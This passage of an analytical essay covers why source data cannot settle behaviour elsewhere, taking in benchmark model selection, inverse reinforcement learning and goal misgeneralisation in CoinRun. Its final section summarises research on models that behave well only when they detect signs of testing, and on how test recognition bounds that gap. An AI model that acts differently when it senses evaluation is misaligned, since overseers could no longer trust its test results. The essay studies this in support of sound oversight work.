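Most of the benefit may come from the extra templates. On the exam questions, standard training lost 2.3 points under rewording with one template and 0.6 points with five, while PIRL gained 0.6 points. Tang and colleagues treat differences under 1.5 points as inconclusive, and they acknowledge that they have not shown either of the other two components to be necessary. On one medical benchmark, PIRL lost 2.7 points, more than standard training did.

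The remedy also helps only with a narrow range of changes. A second test altered the questions more drastically, for example by making multiple-choice questions open-ended. On a visual mathematics benchmark altered in this way, every method, including PIRL, fell from about 70 per cent to between 21 and 22 per cent. The base model fell just as far, so this loss has little to do with the training template.

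### Does inductive bias break the tie?

Training is more likely to find some tied models than others. Whatever causes this preference is called its *inductive bias*, and it may favour models that also work in the target. On this view, the theorem is correct but describes a danger that seldom arises, because training rarely finds the networks that fail elsewhere. Reizinger and colleagues have some sympathy with this view. They attribute the 43.7 per cent to inductive bias, since nothing in the loss favoured keeping the rule, and *Position* compares the bias to a prior distribution over models.

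The theorem still holds, because a training procedure is a policy like any other. The reply is consistent with this, because it depends only on the bias usually suiting the real world. If it does, average regret is small, as it is with any good prior.

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules produce this result. The simple one moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the correct one moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Every question in training was consistent with both. The test used statements such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", for which the simple rule gives the nonsensical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

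The training data could also include statements that the model only had to copy. Qin and colleagues varied these statements and trained 50 seeds on each version of the data. All the models scored 100 per cent on new examples from the source. But all 50 seeds failed to learn the correct rule when no copied statement had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing", while the models strongly favoured that rule when every copied statement had one.

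Copying a statement doesn't reveal how to turn it into a question. A language with the simple rule and a language with the correct one could supply identical training data, so the two worlds are source-equivalent with either set of statements. The copied statements changed the models' bias without providing evidence about which world was true. The change helped because English uses the correct rule, as Qin and colleagues knew. In a language with the simple rule, the same data would have led the models to the wrong rule.

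With a mixture of both kinds of statement, the result depended on the seed. Runs that settled ended at either 0 or 100 per cent on the test. In other runs, the test score swung back and forth during training while the source score stayed perfect, so even when training stops can determine how these models behave elsewhere.

McCoy and colleagues' data also give reason not to trust the bias in general. Across all the pairs that share their words but not their meaning, the average copy of BERT was right 28 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so most copies leaned towards the shortcut. On passive sentences, no copy was right more than 4 per cent of the time about, for example, whether "The senators were helped by the managers" implies that the senators helped the managers. The image networks that classified digits by their ink instead of their shape also leaned towards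 a shortcut.

A preference for simplicity can lead training to the wrong rule. In Proposition B.6, Tang and colleagues suppose that training chooses the least complex model among those with the highest reward. Under this assumption, if a shortcut matches the correct rule on every training input and is less complex, training will never choose the correct rule. They do not claim that real training works this way. Simplicity is also often a good guide, and the proposition does not establish how often the simpler rule is wrong.

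If models trained from different seeds disagree in the target, the source data do not determine behaviour there, but agreement may reflect either good data or a bias that all the models share. The 50 models that Qin and colleagues trained without the crucial statements agreed with one another and were all wrong. D'Amour and colleagues describe their method as conservative because changing the seed explores only some of the models that would score equally well in the source. Deliberately training models to disagree can explore more of them.

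Larger models and richer data may well have better biases. Zhao and colleagues' larger Qwen model learned reliably, while the smaller one was erratic, and the newer model in Tang and colleagues' tests was less sensitive to wording. But when D'Amour and colleagues also tested a much larger image classifier with more pre-training, its copies still differed far more on altered photographs than on clear ones. A team that wants to rely on inductive bias needs a record of how similar training has performed in targets that someone has checked. The training data in that record must closely resemble the team's own, because Qin and colleagues reversed their models' preference just by changing which sentences the models copied.

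## What does the barrier mean for choosing a model by its benchmark score?

A team that picks the top model on a leaderboard follows a source-confined policy. The models are the candidates, the benchmark is the source and the team's own work is the target. The world θ includes whatever the benchmark doesn't determine about that work, such as which questions people will ask, what the right answers are and how much harm a wrong answer does. Chen and colleagues remark that two models often perform alike on public benchmarks and very differently elsewhere. The theorem can apply even when the models' scores differ, as with the clinic's two treatments.

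### Three models and two rankings

Suppose a hospital wants a model to answer staff questions about drugs. It finds a benchmark of factual questions that scores each model by the percentage it answers correctly. A model may decline to answer, but this earns nothing, just like a wrong answer. The table gives results per 100 questions for three imaginary models.

| Model | Right (the benchmark score) | Wrong | Declined | Value if staff check answers | Value if staff rely on answers |
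|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 70 | 25 | 5 | 70 | 45 |
| Birch | 66 | 10 | 24 | 66 | 56 |
| Cedar | 60 | 2 | 38 | 60 | 58 |

In one world, staff look up every answer before acting on it, so a wrong answer does no harm. In the other, they act on what they read, and a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. The models rank in opposite orders in the two worlds. The hospital can't learn which world it is in by rerunning the benchmark, because its staff's habits don't affect the scores.

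Picking the leader, Ash, gives the hospital a regret of 0 if staff check answers and 13 if they rely on them. Cedar's regrets are 10 and 0, and Birch's are 4 and 2. Birch is therefore the safest single choice, although it leads in neither world. The hospital could do slightly better by sending two questions in fifteen to Ash and the rest to Birch, which gives a regret of about 3.5 in either world.

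The hospital doesn't need to know the harm exactly. Let c be the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. Ash is best if c is below 0.27, Cedar is best if c is above 0.75, and Birch is best in between. If Ash gave only 2 wrong answers instead of 25, it would be best for every c, and the hospital could safely choose it by its score.

### Problems that more or better testing can fix

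Benchmarks can mislead for several other reasons, and people often run these together with non-identifiability.

Ash's lead over Birch might be luck. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 2 points if the models' mistakes are independent, so a lead of 4 points is not quite conclusive. With 100,000 questions, the standard error falls to 0.2 points. The hospital would then know that Ash gives more right answers, but not how much harm Ash's wrong answers would do.

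Ash might also have seen the questions during training. Testers can detect this *contamination* by writing new questions of the same kind and keeping them private. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, has both public and private questions. Across 86 models in October 2026, scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average, which is good evidence that the public questions had not inflated the scores. But because the private questions test the same thing as the public ones, this agreement is not evidence of how well the models would perform in anyone's own use.

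A developer who tries many versions of a model and keeps the top scorer is partly selecting for luck. If 48 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 1.4 points, the winner would on average score about 3 points above its true level. Retesting it on fresh questions removes this advantage. Fresh questions won't help if the developer has tuned the model to the benchmark's style, because new questions in that style will also inflate its score. That case is closer to the barrier, and whether it does harm depends on how much the style differs from real work.

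Finally, the target may be harder than the benchmark. If all three models scored 20 points lower in the hospital than on the benchmark, their ranking would stay the same, so choosing the model with the highest benchmark score would still give zero regret.

### How often does the order change?

Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, measured how well model rankings carry over to new conditions in biology. For each task, they trained 48 small neural networks that differed in settings such as width, depth and learning rate. They ranked the networks by their error on *validation* data, which come from the same range as the training data, and then by their error in a simulated deployment. The correlation between the two rankings is the *rank transfer*, which is negative if the order tends to reverse. They repeated the process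 with new data splits and new networks.

| Task | Deployment data | Rank transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of molecules | Random, structurally new or deliberately mismatched molecules | 0.44 to 0.77 |
| Response to drugs | Drugs absent from training | 0.19 |
| Variants of amylase, an enzyme | Changes at different positions in the protein | 0.01 |
| Variants in a protein's hydrophobic core | Variants fitter than any in training | −0.10 |

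A change of conditions doesn't always change how models rank. Even when Nagarsekar and colleagues deliberately made the training and deployment molecules different, rank transfer was 0.72 for one property, lipophilicity. Choosing by validation error was still reasonable there, since the network it selected had an average error of 0.650, compared with 0.673 for a network picked at random.

For the hydrophobic core, validation error was a poor guide to deployment error. The network with the lowest validation error had a mean squared error of 22.92 in deployment, while the best of the 48 networks had 20.58. The regret is 2.34, or 11 per cent of the best network's error. Choosing by the number of parameters alone worked better.

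Validation and deployment favoured different settings because the networks trained only on variants of below-median fitness, while every deployment variant was fitter than all of those. Validation therefore tested predictions within the training range, and deployment tested predictions beyond it. The networks that did best in deployment had about twice the learning rate and four times the width of those that did best in validation, with less regularisation (pressure to keep the fitted function simple). Many functions fit the low-fitness data but give different predictions at higher fitness, and more validation data from the low range would not show which function was right.

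#### Rank transfer is not regret

Rank transfer describes the whole order, but a team usually deploys only one model. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on a benchmark. If they rank 1, 5, 4, 3, 2 in use, rank transfer is zero, but the benchmark leader is still the best choice, so regret is zero. If they rank 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 in use, rank transfer is 0.9, but the benchmark leader is the wrong choice. Regret is the gap between the top two models' performance in use, which could be large or trivial.

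The measure of success in the target also matters. Nagarsekar and colleagues' figures exclude *collapsed* networks, in which nearly all the internal units have stopped responding. On amylase, these networks did badly in validation but well in deployment, and including them changes rank transfer from 0.01 to −0.75. They did well because the task was so hard that, in 18 of 20 repetitions, no working network had a lower error than a constant prediction of the training average, which is roughly what a collapsed network produces. Such a network can't help a biologist choose which variants to make, even if its error is low, because it predicts roughly the same value for all of them.

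### Can a property of the network replace the benchmark?

When validation fails, a team might look for signs of quality inside the trained network. A popular one is *flatness*, meaning that small changes to the weights barely raise the training loss. Researchers have associated flatness with good performance on new data since the 1990s. Nagarsekar and colleagues expected flatness to help most where validation was least reliable. They tried a standard measure of the curvature of the loss, and another that needs less computation and is based on how strongly the network's units respond to the training examples.

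Neither reliably fixed the problem. On the hydrophobic core, ranking networks by validation and the low-compute measure together raised the mean squared error by 0.73 compared with validation alone. Among networks of the same design, the sharper ones did better there. The combination did help on the mismatched lipophilicity data. On amylase, the low-compute measure seemed to beat validation in all 20 repetitions because it tended to select collapsed networks, typically one with 99.8 per cent of its units dead.

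On the molecular tasks, the easily computed measure did correlate with the *generalisation gap*, which is the deployment loss minus the training loss. But a network with a smaller gap can still have a higher deployment loss. For example, a network with a training loss of 10 and a gap of 2 has a deployment loss of 12, while one with a training loss of 3 and a gap of 6 has a deployment loss of 9.

The theorem explains why no measure of this kind can come with a guarantee. Flatness depends only on the network and its training data, so a policy that uses it is still source-confined. Like inductive bias, flatness can improve the choice of model only if it happens to suit the target.

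*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results with image classifiers. The researchers trained many versions of three small networks on clear photographs, then tested them on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded copies. The aim was to pick the version whose accuracy fell least between training and the degraded photographs. Choosing by a measure of each network's sharpness gave an average regret of 0.132, on a scale where 0 is the best available choice and 1 the worst. Choosing by accuracy on clear validation photographs gave 0.178, and choosing at random gave 0.394.

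The advantage of sharpness over validation accuracy is small compared with the uncertainty in both figures. Nakai and colleagues also point out that a small fall in accuracy is a different goal from high accuracy. More surprisingly, choosing by validation *loss* gave a regret of 0.435, no better than chance. Loss and accuracy came from the same validation photographs, so a team with a good source can still choose a poor model by using the wrong score.

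### Champions of synthetic problems

Cenikj, Tuba and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Real-World Generalizability of Algorithm Selection Models*, studied a similar choice among eight optimisation algorithms, which search for the input that minimises a given function. Academics usually compare such algorithms on collections of artificial mathematical functions. They used two of these collections, along with problems in planning robot movements and drone flight paths. They scored each algorithm from 0, for the best result any of the eight found, to 1, for the worst.

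On artificial functions with 6 to 18 variables, the algorithm EBOwithCMAR had the best average score. On robot problems with 6 variables, the best was APGSK-IMODE, which is usually among the weakest of the eight algorithms. It scored 0.18, where lower is better, and its nearest rival scored 0.48. Choosing EBOwithCMAR for these problems would therefore have meant a regret of at least 0.30. A small change in the target, from 6 variables to 12, was enough to make EBOwithCMAR the best choice on the robot problems, with APGSK-IMODE far behind.

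Cenikj and colleagues also trained a model to choose an algorithm for each problem based on the problem's measurable features. When they trained it on one collection of problems and tested it on another, it only occasionally beat a simple baseline that ignored the features and relied on the algorithms' average scores in training. This was partly because the model often behaved like the baseline. After training on one of the artificial collections, it picked EBOwithCMAR 90 per cent of the time.

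Training on all four collections together gave better results than the baseline. This is consistent with the theorem, because the training data then included robot and drone problems as well as artificial functions.

### Better models tend to be better everywhere

Benchmark scores are a better guide to choosing a model than these examples suggest. Miller, Taori and colleagues compared the accuracy of many image classifiers on familiar and shifted data in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). The two accuracies were strongly correlated for several kinds of shift, including new photographs of everyday objects, satellite images and pictures of wild animals. The correlation held across network designs, training set sizes and lengths of training, but it was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for slides of human tissue.

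In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) later reported worse exceptions, in which models with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy on shifted data. They argued that earlier studies could have missed such cases because of how those studies selected their models. The usual pattern therefore holds for many real tasks and models, but a new task may not follow it.

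Language models show a similar pattern across tasks. When Ho and colleagues predicted benchmark scores from their capability scale, the predictions accounted on average for 81 per cent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71 per cent on those with more than 25. One number per model could not predict scores this well if models' strengths on different benchmarks were unrelated. Someone who knows only that one model is far above another on this scale can reasonably choose the higher one for a new task.

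Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a software engineering test, but several of them did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that developers optimise for different things.

#### Why this may not order the leaders

Benchmark scores can correlate strongly with scores in use across all models and still put the top models in a nearly random order, because the correlation comes mostly from large differences between good and bad models. Suppose benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across all the models on the market. Each model's score in use equals its benchmark score plus a deviation that reflects how well its particular strengths suit the work. If these deviations are independent and have a standard deviation of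 4 points, the correlation between benchmark scores and scores in use is 0.93.

If the deviations are normally distributed, a model that leads another by 20 points on the benchmark will be worse in use only about twice in 10,000 cases. With a 2-point lead, the order reverses 36 per cent of the time. Among leading models whose benchmark scores have a standard deviation of only 1 point, the correlation between benchmark score and performance in use falls to 0.24. If ten models tie on the benchmark, a team that picks one at random will on average get a model about 6 points worse in use than the best of the ten. Copies of one network that differ only in their random seed can be an extreme case of such a tie.

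Buyers are often in this position, because they have already ruled out the weak models. In Ho and colleagues' data, the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of one another, which is about four months of progress at the frontier's rate of 0.55 units a year. Nakai and colleagues make the same point about versions of one network. For one of their designs, many measures that looked useful on average did little better than chance at ranking versions with different learning rates, but were more reliable when the versions differed in weight decay, a form of regularisation.

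### Guessing and the Intelligence Index in late 2026

The hospital's problem with Ash, Birch and Cedar has a close parallel among current models. The AA-Omniscience benchmark consists of difficult factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Its *hallucination rate* is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of questions the model answered wrongly, answered only partly or declined. In practice, this measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly.

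In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, in an article titled *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which took first place on the same index in October, had a rate of 11 per cent at high effort. The effort settings differ, so the gap may not be due entirely to the models. A buyer who looked only at the top two places on the index would not have known that one model guessed five times as readily as the other.

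The index does include this test. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* defines the index as an average of nine evaluations, with equal weight for office work, coding, science and general ability. AA-Omniscience makes up 15 per cent of the index, with 10 percentage points for right answers and 5 for not guessing. The 48-point gap in guessing therefore changes the index by only 2.4 points. A model could offset this by scoring 16 points higher on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test weighted at 15 per cent. For comparison, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 57 for that model, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, against a median of 44 for comparable models.

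No choice of weights would suit everyone. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that a test with no penalty for wrong answers gives developers a reason to make their models attempt every question. It added that such attempts can be useful in coding, where a failed attempt may do little harm, but that a model should never make up facts. A programmer and a pharmacist should therefore weight the same results differently. According to the methodology, the index may not apply directly to every use.

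Scores on AA-Omniscience show how much this can matter. The benchmark's *net score* is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones per 100 questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at maximum effort, answers 68 per cent of questions correctly and has a net score of 46, which implies that it answers about 22 per cent wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54, which, together with its hallucination rate, implies that it answers about 59 per cent correctly and 5 per cent wrongly.

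If wrong answers do no harm, Claude Fable 5.1 is about 9 points better than Carbon. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, Carbon is 8 points better. The two are level when the harm is slightly more than half the good. A buyer can find all these figures on the test's own page, so the models' tendency to guess is identifiable, but the page doesn't show how much harm a wrong answer would do in the buyer's own work.

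### When the benchmark asks for something nobody could find out

A benchmark's questions can also introduce non-identifiability. In *LLM-IDEA*, Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026) found this in DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark that tests whether AI models can discover physical laws. Each task is a simulated universe with its own law of force. The model runs experiments on moving particles, then has to predict new trajectories and explain the law. Another language model grades the explanation against a list of criteria. To pass, a model needs both accurate predictions and a good explanation.

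Shetty and Braga-Neto checked whether the permitted experiments could settle what the criteria ask for. In two of the eleven public universes, they could not. The force there weakens with distance r in proportion to

1 / r^(3 − 2α),

where α comes from a mathematical object called a fractional operator. The top grade goes to explanations that name this operator instead of an ordinary power law. But with α = 0.5, the formula is simply 1/r², which is an ordinary power law with exponent 2. The two descriptions give exactly the same force at every distance, so they agree about every experiment.

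The benchmark's published results cover thirteen models, each run five times in every universe. In the two universes with this flaw, a model's average predictions were accurate in 15 cases, and the explanation fell short in all of them. In the universes where the default experiment could settle every criterion, explanations fell short in 5 of 9 such cases. Shetty and Braga-Neto had registered their prediction of this difference in advance, and they calculate a probability of 0.012 that chance alone would produce one at least this large.

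This evidence is weaker than it looks, because 11 of the 15 cases come from a universe whose criteria also contain a plain mistake. The criteria describe a force that weakens more slowly than ordinary gravity would in two dimensions, but the simulated force weakens faster, so a model could fail there for giving the right answer. Without that universe, the comparison is 4 of 4 against 5 of 9, and the corresponding probability is 0.18. The mathematical point doesn't depend on these counts, since no experiment can distinguish two names for the same force.

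For a team that wants to predict trajectories, this non-identifiability is harmless, like the redundant parameters in U = θ₁θ₂F. It becomes a problem because of the grading criteria. If two models have both learned the force law, a difference in their grades on this criterion reflects how they describe the law, so a laboratory can't use it to tell which model is better at experimenting.

Low scores alone do not reveal this kind of flaw. In another universe, the force depends on the radius of a hidden extra dimension. Only 5 of the 65 experiments that Shetty and Braga-Neto considered could measure that radius precisely enough, but every model could have run those 5. All six models with accurate predictions still failed to explain the law. They could have done better with a different experiment, so it is fair to mark them down. To tell a question with this flaw from one that is only hard, the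 benchmark's designers have to compare the rival explanations across the permitted experiments, ideally before they publish the questions.

### What a benchmark report can honestly claim

A benchmark report can give each model's scores on certain tasks, at certain settings, with their uncertainty. If the tasks are a fair sample of some larger set, the report can also show which model is best on that set. A claim about which model is best for a hospital or a law firm needs a further assumption about how the benchmark relates to the work done there, and the report should state that assumption.

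Past experience can support such an assumption. Nagarsekar and colleagues recommend that studies of selection methods report rank transfer, compare each method with validation and with simple baselines, and check the chosen models for collapse. A benchmark's publisher could similarly check how well its earlier rankings predicted performance in particular kinds of work. The most useful figure for a buyer would be the regret from choosing the leader, measured among models with similar scores. A high correlation across every model on the market would be much less informative, because few buyers choose between the best model and the worst.

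Reports can also let readers choose the weights by giving separate counts of right, wrong and declined answers. A single score combines the models' measured behaviour with a judgement about what matters, which the benchmark cannot measure. A summary of the two models above could be that Claude Fable 5.1 gives more right answers on these questions and Gemini 4 Carbon gives far fewer wrong ones.

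## Can behaviour in one environment reveal the goal an agent will pursue in another?

Benchmark scores describe how a model performs on certain tasks. A developer who also knew the model's goal could predict what it would do in untested situations. But behaviour in one environment usually fits several goals, and those goals can lead to opposite choices in another.

Here, the unknown θ is the *reward function* of an agent, which may be a person, an animal or a machine. This function assigns a number to each outcome according to how strongly the agent favours it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer chooses a reward function and a program searches for actions that earn as much reward as possible. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function from actions, much as Jin and colleagues' observer tried to infer an expert's cost. Ng and Russell (2000) studied how to do this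 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

Researchers hope that a reward will still apply in environments where a record of actions does not. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell as calling the reward the most transferable definition of a task. For example, a robot given the driver's goal could plan a route on any road, while one that copies the driver's steering can follow only one road.

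### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell found that a large set of rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons:

- If every outcome has the same reward, all behaviour is optimal, including whatever the observer saw.
- Multiplying every reward by ten changes no choices.
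- Two different rewards may recommend the same actions in the situations observed.

The change of scale is harmless, but the third reason can lead to wrong predictions in a new environment. A commuter who always walks may enjoy the exercise or may dislike paying for the bus. If the bus becomes free, a commuter who enjoys the exercise will still walk, while one who only dislikes paying will ride.

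Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the most. This tie-breaking rule excludes the reward that treats all outcomes alike, but it adds no evidence about why the commuter walks.

How much an observer can learn also depends on how the agent makes choices. An agent that always takes the best action reveals only which action is best. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent takes each action with probability proportional to e^(β × value), where β measures how consistently it chooses well. It makes large mistakes less often than small ones, so an observer can use the frequency of each mistake to infer how much better one option is than another.

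Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that unlimited data from a Boltzmann-rational agent are enough to find a reward that correctly ranks all possible ways of behaving in the source environment. People fit this model only roughly, but if an agent does fit it, not knowing the exact reward does no harm as long as the environment stays the same.

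### A gamble that changes value

Suppose an agent can take a sure option worth 1.4 or a gamble that leads to A or B with equal chance. One possible reward function assigns 1 to both A and B, and another assigns 2 to A and 0 to B. The gamble is worth 1 on average under both, so a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 takes the sure option about 60 per cent of the time under either. Even a million observed choices would not show which reward function the agent has.

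In the target, the gamble leads to A 90 per cent of the time.

| Reward for A | Reward for B | Gamble's value, source | Gamble's value, target | Better option, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Sure option |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.8 | Gamble |

Someone choosing on the agent's behalf in the target environment loses 0.4 by choosing wrongly, whichever reward is true. Chen and colleagues' theorem implies that no amount of watching the agent in the source environment can guarantee an expected regret below 0.2.

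Other rewards that fit the source can make the gamble worth any amount in the target. If a and b are the rewards for A and B, they fit the source when 0.5a + 0.5b = 1, and they make the gamble worth v in the target when 0.9a + 0.1b = v. These two equations have a solution for every v. For example, rewards of 12.25 for A and −10.25 for B make the gamble worth 1 in the source and 10 in the target.

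Skalse and Abate prove the general result in Lemma 114 for rewards that may depend on the state an action leads to. If an action's outcome probabilities differ at all between source and target, the reward function can be changed so that the action's expected reward stays the same in the source but takes any chosen value in the target. This can be done separately for every action whose probabilities change, so source data alone are not enough to determine which of those actions is best in the target.

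A slippery grid illustrates the problem. An agent that tries to move right lands directly to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal chance. The other directions work the same way. One reward gives 1 for any landing to the right and −1 for any landing to the left. Another could give −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for either diagonal on that side, with the signs reversed on the left. Trying to move right earns 1 on average under both, and trying to move up or down earns 0. If the floor stops being slippery, the agent lands exactly where it aims, so it moves right under the first reward and left under the second.

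A change in patience can have a similar effect. Suppose an agent values a reward tomorrow at 90 per cent of the same reward today. A loan that pays 90 today and costs 100 tomorrow is worth nothing to this agent, so it behaves just like an agent with no interest in money. If both agents later value tomorrow's rewards at 80 per cent, the loan is worth 10 to the first and still nothing to the second. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity rules out a general guarantee whenever the discount changes, unless actions have no influence on what happens next.

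### How much does a small change matter?

Skalse and Abate also prove that, even when the transition probabilities differ only slightly between source and target, some rewards that fit the source equally well can be almost as far apart in the target as their distance measure allows. A reward learned on a slightly slippery floor could therefore be badly wrong on a dry one.

This is because the lemma allows rewards of any size. If the probability of A rises from 50 to 51 per cent, the gamble beats the sure option only if the reward for A exceeds 21 and the reward for B is below −19. Few people who value the sure option at 1.4 would value A and B so differently.

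An observer with good reason to think that both rewards lie between 0 and 2 can conclude that the sure option is best under every reward that fits, provided the chance of A stays between 30 and 70 per cent. The clinic's limits on recovery rates work in the same way. Watching the agent under several different odds can narrow the possibilities further.

Another approach is to favour some rewards over others. Skalse and Abate point out that if the true reward is probably simple or sparse, a learner that favours such rewards may find one close to it. But simplicity and sparsity can favour different rewards, as they do in the gamble. Rewards of 1 and 1 are simpler because both outcomes count equally, while 2 and 0 are sparser because only one outcome counts. The observer needs some other reason to choose between them.

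The lemma also does not apply to rewards that do not depend on where an action leads. For example, if someone gambles only for the thrill of the spin, changing the odds does not change how rewarding a spin is.

### CoinRun and goals learned in training

Engineers usually write the reward function used to train an AI system, but they may still not know the system's goal. Training only favours behaviour that earns the reward, and an agent can earn it in training while pursuing something else that happens to coincide with it.

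*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. One used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels and learned to reach the coin reliably.

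Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. "Goal" here means the reward that the agent's behaviour appears to maximise.

The training reward was exactly what the designers intended, so correcting it could not have prevented the failure. "Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points in every training level, just as shape and hue predicted the same label for every source image of a handwritten digit.

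The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than just going right, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with a wall that it could pass through. It reached this wall 114 times and kept going right every time. But the *critic*, a part of the system that estimates future reward and guides the agent's learning, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether the coin was visible made no clear difference to them. So two parts of the same system, trained together, had learned different substitutes for the coin.

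A maze experiment shows that the intended goal can be ambiguous. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the designer wanted lines or yellow things, and nothing in training distinguished these goals.

#### Telling a wrong goal from incompetence

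An agent that misses the coin may have the wrong goal or may be lost. To distinguish these cases, Langosco and colleagues propose comparing the explanation that the agent was heading for some goal with the explanation that it was following a fixed rule for reacting to its surroundings. They tested this on artificial paths in a small grid. The probability that the agent was heading for a goal was 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to the wrong square and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments, and it needs a record of what the agent did after the environment changed.

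#### What later work found

More varied training can fix the CoinRun problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agent ignored it much less often in the test. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the original failure and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

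Other tasks may need more variety. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could appear. The agent kept relying on the corner location until the area was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always there.

*CoinRun* (2023) reports success with a different method, in which the agent kept learning in levels where the coin had moved but received no reward information there. This agent was not confined to the source environment, because it had access to the target levels.

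A third approach changes how training weighs rare levels. Suppose the coin is away from the right end in one training level in a thousand. An agent that always misses it there, but otherwise plays perfectly, still earns 99.9 per cent of the possible reward, so training for a high average does little to correct this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that instead tries to reduce the agent's largest regret, meaning its shortfall from the best possible reward. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training only approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret.

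In the accompanying grid-world experiments, current regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, though they did not always find the solution the theory requires. These methods can give more weight to a rare level where two goals call for different behaviour. If no available level does this, pursuing the wrong goal causes no regret for training to reduce.

### Can a test show that a model is aligned?

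Developers test language models for *alignment*, meaning that a model behaves according to the goals and rules its developers intend. They might make harmful requests and count how often the model refuses. The test is the source environment and ordinary use is the target. Unlike the CoinRun levels, a test may contain signs that it is a test, and the model may respond to them.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) analyses the case where a model can behave differently when there are signs of a test. Good behaviour in the tests then narrows the possibilities only to a class of models, which may include some that behave well everywhere and some that behave well only when tested. The wording or format of the prompts may be enough of a sign, even if the model does not understand what a test is.

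The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The testers observe only a finite set of interactions.
2. The possible models include some that respond to signs of testing.
3. At least two possible models behave identically in all the tested interactions and differently in some others.

The argument depends almost entirely on the third assumption, which makes the two possibilities source-equivalent. The second assumption helps to explain why such a pair might exist, and why more tests of the same kind may not help, because the new tests contain the same signs as the old ones.

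In a simulated example, an agent must cross a grid without falling into lava. The safe route always has guardrails in the tests but only half the time in later use. One agent avoids the lava regardless, while another takes a dangerous short cut when it detects few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs, both failed about 0.01 per cent of the time. In later use, the first failed 0.02 per cent of the time and the second 48 per cent. Santos-Grueiro chose the agents' rules, so these figures do not show how often such a gap occurs.

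Another agent in the example has no second objective but depends on the guardrails to find its way, so it also fails when they are missing. A developer could not tell from good test results whether a model was fragile in this way or had learned to switch objectives.

Santos-Grueiro also shows that a small language model can behave as required during testing and differently elsewhere, and argues from this that inductive bias does not reliably exclude such models. That goes a little too far, because a model built for the purpose shows that such models are possible, but not that ordinary training tends to produce them.

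#### How well would the model have to recognise a test?

Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and use, based on how well the model's input distinguishes the two. If the input doesn't distinguish them at all, the model's overall behaviour must be the same in both. If half of all interactions are tests and the best possible guess based on the input is right 60 per cent of the time, the frequency of any given response can differ by at most 20 percentage points between tests and use.

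The input includes the task as well as any accidental clues. If users ask for things that testers never ask for, the agent can identify the setting from the request alone. Developers can therefore get a small limit only if their tests closely resemble real use.

#### What tests can still do

Tests measure performance within their own range and find specific failures. A single harmful answer proves that a model does not always refuse, whatever its goal. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that testing is useless or that good behaviour is a sign of deception. Nor does Santos-Grueiro claim that the theorem applies to every kind of model, since tests might identify how a model behaves in general if it were too simple to respond to context.

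A long run of good results is also informative. If a model gives no harmful answers to 3,000 independently chosen requests, a developer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in a thousand requests of that kind would get a harmful answer.

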